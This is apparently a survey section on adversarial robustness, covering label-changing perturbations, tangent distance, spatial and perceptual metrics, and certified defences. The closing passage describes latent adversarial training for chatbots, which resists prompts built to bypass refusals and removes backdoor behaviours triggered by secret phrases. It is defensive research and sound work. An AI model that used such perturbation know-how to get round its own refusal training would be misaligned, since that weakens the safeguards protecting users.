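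Jacobsen and colleagues trace part of the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which a network can minimize without using every feature that predicts the label. In one test, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training digit, in a position that indicated the class. An ordinary network made no training errors but misclassified 74% of test digits that lacked the extra pixel. A loss that penalizes label information left in the unused numbers reduced the reversible network's error from 57% to 35%.

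None of these networks had robust training, so excessive invariance can arise without it. But robust training explicitly trains a network to be invariant within the ball, and if the ball contains points with a different true label, the network is trained to mislabel them.

### Why no radius suits every change

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) add to the definition the requirement that x* lie within ε of x. Without a distance limit, finding an example is trivial, because any digit that the classifier misreads as an 8 would count as an altered version of every 8. They also require x* to have a recognisable new label, so an image reduced to noise does not count.

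They call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. L2 distance does not meet this definition, because the thin 3 drawn in straight strokes is at most 4.5 from a 5 but at least 6.3 from a copy of itself moved one column sideways.

No radius around that 3 handles both changes. A ball with a radius below 6.3 leaves out the shifted 3, so a model can satisfy the training goal and still misclassify it. A ball with a radius of 4.5 or more contains the 5, so a model that answers "3" throughout the ball misclassifies the 5. A ball with a radius between 4.5 and 6.3 has both faults. In general, let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with another recognisable label. If some input with the same label as x is farther away than ε*(x), a radius below ε*(x) allows oversensitivity, and a larger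 radius forces excessive invariance.

The argument is stronger against large radii than against small ones. If the ball contains the 5, a model that predicts the same label throughout the ball must misclassify one of the two digits. A small ball that excludes the shifted 3 doesn't constrain how the model classifies it, but the model may still get it right, for instance because it was trained on shifted digits.

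Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance, which would avoid the problem, is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance for digits, we could store one labelled picture of each of the ten digits and give any new digit the label of the closest picture. If the new digit is a 7, alignment guarantees that the stored 7 is closer than the other nine pictures, so this nearest-neighbour classifier is always right. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 when the classifier gives two inputs the same label and 1 otherwise.

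The lemma rules out an easy way to get a perfect distance, but a useful ball needs much less. Alignment requires every possible 3 to be closer to x than any image of another digit. The ball requires only that no image of another digit lies within ε of x, and L2 distance can meet that requirement for a small enough ε even if it isn't aligned.

### Digits that changed within the radius

Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits to test whether the balls on which models are robust contain inputs with a different true label. They measured the changes in L∞ and in L0, which counts the pixels that differ, rather than in L2.

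Their automated method searches the training images of other digits for a close match to a test digit, rotating the images by up to 20 degrees, shifting them by up to 6 pixels, and slanting and resizing them. For L∞, it moves each pixel of the test digit towards the match by at most 0.3 or 0.4. For L0, it groups the pixels that differ strongly into clusters and tries copying different combinations of clusters. It uses an image-generating network to pick the most convincing result, which halves the number of changed pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the limit.

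Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original. People almost never disagreed on unaltered digits. The last column of the table converts each limit into the largest L2 distance it allows.

| How the image was made | Limit on the change | Images with a new label | L2 distance, at most |
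|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | L0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | about 5.1 |
| Automated | L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 8.4 |
| By hand | L∞, 0.3 | 26% | 8.4 |
| Automated | L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 11.2 |
| By hand | L∞, 0.4 | 88% | 11.2 |

Yang and colleagues found that balls of L∞ radius 0.3 around MNIST training images of different classes do not overlap. Yet about a quarter of the handmade digits were within 0.3 of the original and had a different label.

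The clearest failure involved a model with a certificate, which proves that the model's answer is constant but not that it is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues published the model in 2019, with a certified accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST at an L∞ radius of 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. (The introduction to Tramèr and colleagues' paper gives 60%.) On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The errors came from the constant answer that the certificate correctly guaranteed. People gave new labels to 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that never changed its answer would agree with them about 63% and 12% of the time.

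### What the digits say about L2

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network trained in an L2 ball of radius 2. The table shows how often three networks agreed with people on the images whose label had changed.

| Images with a new label | Ordinary network | Trained in the L∞ ball of 0.3 | Trained in the L2 ball of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| L∞, 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

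Only the 0% figure comes from images inside the ball used in training. The L2 column therefore shows that training in the L2 ball made the network less responsive to meaningful changes well beyond that ball. It does not show that the true label changes within an L2 distance of 2.

L∞ training also produced invariance beyond the radius at which the network was robust. A network trained at a radius of 0.2 was only 6% accurate under attack at 0.3, yet it agreed with people less often than the ordinary network on digits altered by 0.3 or more. The larger the training radius, the lower the agreement with people. A preliminary paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), had already reported that robust models were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial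 Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) found the same with a different network and 100 of Tramèr and colleagues' handmade digits. L∞ training at 0.3 raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 88.9% but lowered agreement with people from 80% to 57.9%.

The direct evidence on L2 consists of two altered ImageNet pictures. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, at an L2 distance of 19 from the original, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, at a distance of 22. Random noise of the same L2 norm was imperceptible. A model that classifies the goldfinch correctly and gives the same answer everywhere within a distance of 19 would misclassify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

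These distances are six to seven times the reference radius of 3.0 for ImageNet, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that replacing a small object takes a smaller change. If replacing an object changes each colour value by 0.3 on average (root mean square), a distance of 19 is enough to replace about 1,340 pixels, or a square 37 pixels wide. A distance of 3 is enough for only 33 pixels, less than a square 6 pixels wide. Few labelled objects are that small in a picture 224 pixels wide, so for most pictures, replacing the object would probably require a distance greater than 3.0.

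### Why the test score stays high

The certified model did not do badly on test images, even though it ignores meaningful changes. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how datasets are made. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so even an endless supply of them might contain none of the altered digits. The model can then fit the training data while keeping the label constant within balls that are too large.

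To do well on new test images, the model also needs features that people do not use but that predict the label in the dataset and are robust to large changes. Tramèr and colleagues call these overly robust features. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST but would help little with an 8 drawn with a different pen.

They make the point precisely with an artificial problem. The true label is the sign of a number x₁, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second number, x₂, is +1 or −1 and has almost no connection with the label in the world at large, but cleaning the dataset makes the two agree in, say, 95% of cases. Consider a classifier that returns the sign of x₂:

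- No change smaller than 1 alters its answer, so its robust accuracy on the dataset is 95% at a radius of 0.99.
- A change of just over 0.5 to x₁ reverses the true label without affecting the answer, so every input the classifier gets right has a nearby input that it gets wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues prove this for L∞, but each step changes only one number, and such a change has the same length in L2 as in L∞, so the problem also arises in the L2 ball.

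If engineers know that x₂ is irrelevant, they can vary it at random during training so that the model must use x₁. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues approximated this by rotating and shifting the digits before each L∞ attack. Robust accuracy became harder to achieve as the radius grew, which is a useful sign that the radius is too large. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

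Rauter and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, training on altered digits with their new labels. The automated method's labels were often wrong, and training an ordinary network on them cut its accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%. A network trained with labels from ten people, combined with ordinary adversarial training, reached 79% accuracy under attack and agreed with people 71% of the time on the handmade digits. That is a better balance than adversarial training alone achieved, but the network still agreed with people less often than the undefended one did.

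### CIFAR-10 images that people also mislabel

Radii of 0.3 and 0.4 on MNIST are very large. The usual L∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is 8 brightness steps, or about 0.03. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether labels change even at this smaller radius in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network, the one with 74% robust accuracy that Brau and colleagues describe, failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of those images.

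Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the labellers agreed on a label other than the original, so the attack had apparently changed the image to show a different object. The rest showed no clear object.

The 39% amounts to about 280 images, or 2.8% of the test set. The network and the people both changed their answers on these images, yet the benchmark counts each one as a failure of the network. To be scored as correct on them, a network would have to keep the old label even though people no longer assign it, which is excessive invariance.

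If people would label all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average score on the full benchmark would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues compare this with a limit they derived from training many networks. They fitted the loss of a network with N parameters, trained on D high-quality generated images, with the formula

A/N^α + B/D^β + E

As N and D grow without limit, only E remains. Their fit gives E = 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Another of their fits gives E = 0.52, or about 87%.

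The two estimates of a ceiling near 90% are less firm than their agreement suggests. The formula extrapolates far beyond the best network's 73.7%. The human figure comes from three people who knew the project, and it includes ordinary mistakes. They labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, and their accuracy on the unaltered versions was 25% higher, so they also got more than a tenth of those wrong. But the attack aimed to fool the network, and a search aimed at people might lower their score further.

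Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. A 17-point gap remains, and 72% of the network's original errors are on valid images. Label changes are therefore a reason 100% may be the wrong target, but they don't account for most of the network's shortfall from 100%.

Another argument for a ceiling on robust accuracy is that some labels are uncertain before any attack. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that when people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, over a third no longer had one fixed label. No model can always match a label that people disagree on, with or without a ball around the image.

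### Later work on keeping the two changes apart

Since 2025, several papers have tried to count as adversarial only the changes that preserve the true label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines adversarial perturbations this way, so a change that alters the true label cannot count against the model. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) work out how much difference this restriction makes when both the true label and the model's answer depend on linear scores.

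Let the true score be w*·x and the model's score be w·x. An ordinary L2 attack of length ε can reach the model's boundary if ε‖w‖ ≥ |w·x|.

Vilucchio and colleagues call an attack consistent if it leaves the true score unchanged. Such an attack has to move at right angles to w*, so only w⊥, the part of w at right angles to w*, helps it. The condition becomes

ε‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|

For example, let w* point along the first axis and let w = (4, 3), so ‖w‖ = 5 and ‖w⊥‖ = 3. If the model's score at x is 1, an ordinary attack needs a perturbation of length 0.2, but a consistent one needs about 0.33. If w points in the same direction as w*, no consistent attack exists at any radius. The standard robust error would still count every input within ε of the boundary as an error, although the model is right on both sides of it.

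The standard measure therefore overstates the error due to label-preserving changes. The consistent measure understates it, because it excludes changes that alter the true score but not the label. Vilucchio and colleagues also show that, in a standard Gaussian setting with many dimensions, almost every input has a consistent attack of fixed length unless the model's weights are perfectly aligned with the true ones. Most failures under attack in that setting are real errors by the model.

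Evidence from human viewers since 2025 is more limited. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience, choosing from a few labels, made the same mistakes as the model on two attacked images, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. The note questions whether every change in a model's answer at an L∞ radius of 8 steps should count as a failure, but two images cannot show how common such cases are.

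A larger experiment compared robust networks with people on images outside the ball. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other people did so at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because every human choice matches exactly one of the two disagreeing models. A more informative comparison used 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

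*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* measures how far, in L2 distance, a picture can deteriorate while a model's answer stays the same. Its search found pictures that the model still gave their original label, with nearly full confidence, at distances of about 11 on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training did not make the search less successful. At a distance of 16, the CIFAR-10 pictures were just coloured noise. Such pictures lose their true label without gaining a new one, so they fall outside Tramèr and colleagues' definition, but they show that a model can be far too invariant in some directions while remaining too sensitive in others.

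### Whether the standard radii are small enough

Someone who accepts all the MNIST results can still defend the ball on photographs, because the usual radii there are much smaller. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, take this position for CIFAR-10. They say that L∞ changes of 8 brightness steps are imperceptible, so the true label stays the same. At 16 steps, they judge that some attacked images look partly like another class, and at 32 steps that many have changed label. They base these judgements on example images, not on a panel of people.

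Addepalli and colleagues divide the ball around x into the images that keep the label of x and those that do not. A model should be constant on the first set and follow people's labels on the second. Standard training treats both sets alike, and the harm appears at larger radii. When they raised the training radius from 8 to 16 steps, the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training on unaltered images fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. With TRADES, accuracy under attacks with a radius of 16 steps fell from 19.3% to 10.1%, so training at the larger radius made the network less robust at that radius. Conflicting labels could explain these drops, as Addepalli and colleagues argue, although a harder training problem could also contribute.

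The claim about 8 steps fits most images but is too strong as a rule for all of them, since the 727 exceptions that Bartoldson and colleagues found make up 7.3% of the test set. That share may depend on the network under attack. Gaziv and colleagues found on ImageNet that attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that look meaningful to people, so attacks on more robust ones may reveal more label changes at the same radius.

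The standard L2 radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A change of 8 steps in every number has an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times that radius. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore tested changes that could be much larger than the L2 ball allows, so their 7.3% is not an estimate for that ball. The true label is probably constant in the standard L2 ball around most photographs. The exceptions are likely to be pictures with faint or tiny objects, where a small change can remove what people rely on to recognize the object.

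## Neighbourhoods other than the pixel ball

A different region around an example can replace the pixel ball if the true label is constant within it and engineers can search it for errors or certify the model's answer throughout it. The L2 ball is easy to search and certify, but the true label is reliably constant only in small balls, which leave out most harmless changes. A perfect replacement would need a distance that fully matches the true labels, and building one is as hard as the classification task. Practical alternatives extend the region in directions that people consider harmless.

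### Following known transformations

People can list in advance many changes that preserve a handwritten digit's label, such as small shifts, slight rotations and thicker strokes. Simard, Le Cun and Denker, in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, show a 9 that is closer in L2 distance to a 4 than to another 9, although the two 9s differ mainly in slant and thickness. They built a distance that discounts such differences.

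Rotating an image P by a growing angle α traces a curve through pixel space. With several transformations, the curve becomes a surface with one dimension for each. Ideally, two images would count as close whenever their surfaces come close, but these surfaces generally have no formula, and a search for their nearest points can settle on the wrong ones. Simard and colleagues therefore replace each surface with a flat plane that touches it at the image. For a single transformation the plane is a line:

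s(P, α) ≈ P + αT

Here s(P, α) is the transformed image, and T is the tangent vector, which lists how fast each pixel changes as the transformation begins. To estimate T for rotation, one can rotate the image very slightly, subtract the original and divide by the angle. The tangent distance between images E and P is the shortest distance between their planes:

min over α and β of ‖(E + L_E α) − (P + L_P β)‖

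The columns of L_E and L_P are the tangent vectors of the two images, and α and β now hold one number per transformation. Because the planes are flat, this is a least-squares problem with an exact solution.

For a row of five pixels with brightnesses P = (0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0), half the difference between each pixel's left and right neighbours gives the tangent vector for a shift to the right, T = (−0.2, −0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.2). Shifting the row by half a pixel and blending neighbours gives E = (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2), at an L2 distance of 0.4 from P. If only P may move along its tangent line, P + αT, the best α is T·(E − P)/‖T‖² = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, which is the half-pixel shift. A distance of 0.24 remains because the true path curves away from the line.

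Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998), in *Transformation Invariance in Pattern Recognition*, blur the digits before computing tangents because smoother images follow straighter paths through pixel space when transformed. They report that a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel worked best on 16 by 16 pixel images. More blur could close the lower loop of a 5 and make it look like a 6.

The region of small tangent distance is a tube around a plane, and the true label is not constant throughout it. The plane has no edge, so an image far out on it has a tangent distance of zero from P even if it is illegible. One remedy is a penalty for sliding along the plane, which works like a spring between each image and its position on the plane. Simard and colleagues also tried a hard limit on sliding, but it did not improve their results, because planes in a high-dimensional space are mostly at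 right angles to each other and the best match is rarely far away. The flat approximation even has an advantage over the full surface, because half a turn changes a 6 into a 9. The full rotation curve of a 6 therefore contains both digits, while the tangent line soon leaves the curve.

Tangent distance used seven tangent vectors per digit, for horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, scaling, two kinds of stretching and stroke thickness. On digits from US mail, nearest-neighbour classification had an error rate of 5.9% with L2 distance and 2.6% with tangent distance. Including thickness lowered the tangent-distance error from 3.3% to 2.6%. Two team members who labelled the same test digits by hand got 2.5% wrong. With 60,000 training digits from another collection, Simard and colleagues report error rates of 2.4% for L2 distance, 1.1% for tangent distance and 0.7% for a combination of neural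 networks. They note that built-in knowledge of transformations helps less as the training set grows, because other methods can learn some of it from the data.

A neural network does not compare inputs with stored examples, so Simard, Victorri and colleagues put the same knowledge into training. Their method, tangent propagation, penalises the network when its output G changes along a tangent vector:

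Σᵢ (∇G(xᵢ)·Tᵢ)²

Chapelle and colleagues interpret this as vicinal risk with a Gaussian stretched along the harmless directions. For a linear score w·x + b, round noise with variance σ² in every direction adds σ²‖w‖² to the expected squared loss, while noise along T with variance τ² adds τ²(w·T)². If w = (4, −3) and T = (3, 4), then ‖w‖² is 25 but w·T is zero. Noise along T therefore adds no penalty, whereas round noise would push the model to shrink w. A model trained with noise along T can ignore shifts while staying sensitive to differences between classes.

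Like other gradient penalties at the training examples, tangent propagation guarantees nothing at a fixed distance from them, but it can shorten training. Simard and colleagues trained a network with a single input to have a flat output around three points. This took about 1,300 passes through the data with tangent propagation and about 8,000 with extra shifted examples instead.

### Small rotations and shifts

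Robustness in an L2 ball does not carry over to these transformations because even small ones move an image far in pixel space. If the 20-pixel white line moves sideways by a fraction t of a pixel, 40 pixels change by t each, and the L2 distance is 6.3t. A ball of radius 0.5 therefore includes shifts of only up to 0.08 pixels.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how rotations and shifts affect accuracy. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image width, which is three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts on each test image, and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

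| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | L∞ ball | 98.7% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | Worst of ten random transformations | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ ball | 80.2% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten random transformations | 91.3% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0% | 31.4% |
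| ImageNet | Worst of ten random transformations | 76.1% | 52.8% |

On MNIST, L∞ training made the network much more vulnerable to movement. Shifts without rotation reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 89.8% and the L∞-trained network's to 34.1%. L2-trained networks are also vulnerable to movement. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) attacked them by moving pixels small distances in a smoothly varying pattern, which reduced accuracy to 7.8% on CIFAR-10 and 22.8% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

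The region of rotations and shifts is easy to search because it has only three dimensions. A grid can cover it, which is impossible in a pixel ball. Gradient search, the standard tool in the ball, does poorly here because the loss has many low peaks. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the ordinary network's accuracy only to 62.7%, while trying ten random transformations reduced it to 20.1%. A grid search still can't certify the region, since the network could fail at an angle between two grid points.

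Engstrom and colleagues chose the limits to keep the pictures looking similar, but did not ask people to label them. For most photographs, the label plausibly stays constant. However, a shift can push part of an object out of the frame, which might change the label. When the team put the images on a larger black canvas so that nothing was lost, the ordinary networks' accuracy still fell to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

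Their strongest defence trained the model on the worst of ten random transformations and classified each test image by a vote over several transformed copies. It reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. However, such a defence protects only against the kinds of transformation it was designed for. Combining L∞ changes with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

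### A distance fitted to human choices

Because nobody can list every harmless change to a photograph, a perceptual metric is meant to cover them all with one distance. The best-known example is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). To build it, Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected about 484,000 human judgements (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, 2018). For most of these, people saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted copies, and picked the copy closer to the original, which took about three seconds. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the typical flaws of image-processing networks. In a separate test, people saw two patches one after the other and said whether they were the same.

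A new function fitted directly to these choices failed to generalise. Zhang and colleagues instead started from networks that other researchers had trained for other tasks, such as classification. LPIPS compares two images in three steps.

1. Run both images through the network and keep the outputs of several layers. At each position in the image, a layer produces a list of numbers, one for each feature it detects.
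2. Divide each list by its own L2 length.
3. Subtract the lists of one image from those of the other, multiply each feature's difference by a weight, and square the results. Average over positions, add up the layers and take the square root.

For example, the lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8) in step 2, so they contribute nothing to the distance. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and with weights of 1 their squared difference is 0.08. Zhang and colleagues used the human choices to adjust the weights so that the metric agrees with people more often. Laidlaw and colleagues use the unweighted version, which also agrees with people fairly well.

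If φ(x) is the full list of scaled outputs for image x, unweighted LPIPS is the L2 distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, so its neighbourhoods are L2 balls in the network's feature space. As with any learned representation, the label is constant within such a ball only if the features preserve every difference that matters to people.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on attacked images with about 14,000 human judgements of 2,800 image pairs. People saw an original and an altered version for one second each and said whether the two images were the same. The average LPIPS distance for each attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Even an untrained network gave a distance that matched people's judgements better than L2 did. This supports LPIPS as a measure of whether people notice a change, but it does not show where the true label changes. A high correlation between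 averages can also hide individual images on which the metric is badly wrong.

### Training within an LPIPS radius

Perceptual adversarial training (Laidlaw et al.) keeps the usual objective but takes the inner maximum over all images within an LPIPS distance ε of the training example. All these images are still given the example's label.

Searching an LPIPS neighbourhood is harder than searching an L2 ball. In the ball, the best small step follows the gradient g of the loss. For LPIPS, it follows (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, where J is the matrix that describes how small pixel changes move the features. Suppose the first of two pixels affects the features ten times as strongly as the second, and the loss depends equally on both. The L2 step changes both pixels equally. The LPIPS step changes the second pixel 100 times as much as the first, because changing the second adds less perceptual distance. Moving a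 point back to the edge of the region also has no exact formula. For training, Laidlaw and colleagues use a faster search that maximises the loss minus a penalty for exceeding ε, but this search sometimes returns points outside the region.

They then tested the networks on five attacks that perceptual training had not used. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100.

| Test | L2-trained | LPIPS-trained |
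|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| L2 changes | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| L∞ changes | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| Changes to JPEG compression data | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Small movements of pixels | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| All five attacks | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| Strongest attack within an LPIPS limit | 0.5% | 2.4% |

An image counts under "all five attacks" only if the network classifies it correctly under every one. The gain comes from the movement and recolouring attacks, and the L2-trained network does slightly better on the other three. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gain by noting that attacks people find about equally visible have very different L2 lengths but similar LPIPS lengths. A moderate LPIPS radius can therefore cover all of them, while an L2 ball would need a huge radius to do the same.

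The last row shows a serious weakness in the network trained on the LPIPS region, which gives a wrong answer somewhere in that region for almost every image. On CIFAR-10, the version most resistant to this attack had 9.8% accuracy under it. Its ordinary accuracy was 71.6%, against 85.0% for the L2-trained network. Perceptual training made answers more stable under several changes that people consider minor, but they were still far from constant in the LPIPS region.

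### When the metric is fooled

LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how alike two images are, and attacks can fool that network too. An attack can make two identical-looking images far apart in the metric, so that the region wrongly leaves out a harmless change. It can also make two different-looking images close, so that the region includes an image whose true label may differ. If the label does differ, training teaches the model the wrong answer for that image.

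*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the first error on DreamSim, a newer metric that combines features from three large vision networks. In the dataset used, people had judged which of two variations was closer to a reference image, and DreamSim matched their judgements 96.2% of the time. Ghazanfari and colleagues then altered only the reference image, within a small L2 ball, to make DreamSim rate the other variation as closer.

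| L2 limit on the change | DreamSim agrees with people | LipSim agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1.0 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 72.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.9% | 61.8% |

A change of L2 length 0.5, spread evenly over a picture of standard ImageNet size, shifts each colour value by about a third of one brightness step. In another test, changes of length 1.0 gave an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 between an image and its altered copy, which is more typical of pictures with different content.

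LipSim, their replacement, uses a network f with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 whose output always has length 1. The distance between two images is 1 − f(x)·f(x′). Changing x by δ moves f(x) by at most ‖δ‖, and taking the product with a vector of length 1 can't increase that, so the distance changes by at most ‖δ‖. The same argument certifies a choice between variations x₀ and x₁. If their distances from the reference differ by M, the choice cannot change within an L2 radius of

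M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖

With distances of 0.30 and 0.45 and features 0.5 apart, for instance, the certified radius is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3.

Ghazanfari and colleagues trained f to imitate DreamSim's features on ImageNet and then adjusted it to the human choices. The certified scores are much lower than the scores under attack. The version in the table has a certified score of 62.9% at a radius of 0.14 and 11.2% at 0.42. Training for larger margins raises the score at 0.42 to 23.5%, but lowers agreement on unaltered images to 82.9%.

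LipSim certifies that its metric is stable within an L2 ball of pixels, so the metric meant to replace the pixel ball must still meet a minimum requirement defined by that ball. The certificate proves only stability, and a stable metric could still treat two visibly different objects as alike.

Later work suggests that stability and agreement with people need not conflict as much as LipSim's lower score implies. In 2025, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues found that metrics built on adversarially trained versions of CLIP, one of the networks inside DreamSim, resisted attacks and also matched human choices better than ordinary CLIP did. Learned metrics still give conflicting results, as the 2026 cases in *JLD* show.

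### Certificates in feature space

A classifier can also use LPIPS directly. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, learn a set of labelled points, called prototypes, in the feature space and give each image the label of the closest one. If the nearest prototype of the right class is at distance a and the nearest prototype of any other class is at distance b, the triangle inequality guarantees that the predicted label cannot change within a radius of (b − a)/2.

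Measuring the distance from the image to the flat boundary between two prototypes gives a larger certified radius than the triangle inequality does. This distance is (b² − a²)/(2c), where a and b are the image's distances to the right-class and wrong-class prototypes and c is the distance between the prototypes. With a = 0.5, b = 0.9 and c = 1, the radius is 0.28, compared with 0.20 from the triangle inequality. If each class has several prototypes, we can fix the nearest right-class prototype, and the smallest such distance over all the wrong-class prototypes is still a valid certificate.

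On CIFAR-10, the prototype classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 80.3% and a certified accuracy of 40.5% under LPIPS. An attack reduced its accuracy to 70.3%, so its true robust accuracy lies between 40.5% and 70.3%. The comparable network of Laidlaw and colleagues had an ordinary accuracy of 71.6%, which fell to 9.8% under attack.

The result did not hold for pixel distances. Under attacks in an L2 ball, accuracy was 51% at a radius of 0.14, 5% at the standard radius of 0.5 and zero at 1.0. Evidently, a small change in pixel space can be a large change in the LPIPS features, the same weakness that Ghazanfari and colleagues found in DreamSim. The results of perceptual training had suggested that robustness under LPIPS generally brings robustness to other changes, which Voráček and Hein therefore question.

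Voráček and Hein's certificate also covers points in feature space that no image produces. Feature space has many more dimensions than pixel space, so the features of all possible images occupy only a thin surface in it. Voráček and Hein could not compute that surface exactly, but they raised the certified accuracy considerably by requiring that features are never negative and that the feature vector at each position has a fixed length. The remaining points that no image produces can only make the certified radius smaller than necessary.

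### Text and hidden states

Text can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, because a language model receives a sequence of whole words or word fragments. Counting changed words gives a distance, but adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The model converts each word or fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding, and every later layer turns these lists into new ones, called hidden activations. An L2 ball can be defined around an embedding or a hidden activation.

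Miyato and colleagues applied adversarial training to word embeddings in 2016, for tasks such as classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They moved the embeddings of a whole review a distance ε in the direction that raised the loss fastest, and trained the model to keep its answer. They first fixed the scale of the embeddings, because the model could otherwise enlarge them until a change of length ε had little effect. Because the altered embeddings generally match no real word, they presented the method as a way to improve ordinary accuracy rather than as a defence.

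Latent adversarial training moves the ball to the hidden activations. Let f₁ be the part of the model up to some layer and f₂ the rest. The objective is

min over the weights of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f₂(f₁(x) + δ), y) ]

For a chatbot being trained to refuse dangerous requests, x might be a dangerous request and y a refusal.

1. Run the model on the request and record its activations at the chosen layer.
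2. Use projected gradient steps to find a change δ within the ball that makes a harmful reply more likely.
3. Hold δ fixed and update the weights so that the model refuses even with the change in place.
4. Train on ordinary requests as well, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

The gradient search is possible because activations vary continuously. Searching over actual prompts means trying combinations of words, which usually takes far more computation. Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that latent training usually gave better resistance to unfamiliar attacks, and better performance on ordinary inputs, than adversarial training on the inputs. The same year, Sheshadri and colleagues used a version in which the perturbations are chosen to produce specific harmful replies. Models trained this way resisted prompts designed to bypass refusals better than models trained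 with a strong earlier method that searched over text, and the training took far less computation. It also helped remove hidden behaviours triggered by a secret phrase, although the trainers did not know the phrase. These experiments tested particular attacks, so they do not certify that a model will resist others.

A constant true label is harder to define for a ball of hidden states, because people cannot read a hidden state. As with the LPIPS features, many points in the ball may correspond to no input. The assumption can then only be that people would want the same response to every text whose activations fall inside the ball. Points that no text produces have no true label, so the model's answer there cannot be wrong. Training on those points may still help if it also protects nearby states that real prompts reach, but it uses some of the model's capacity.

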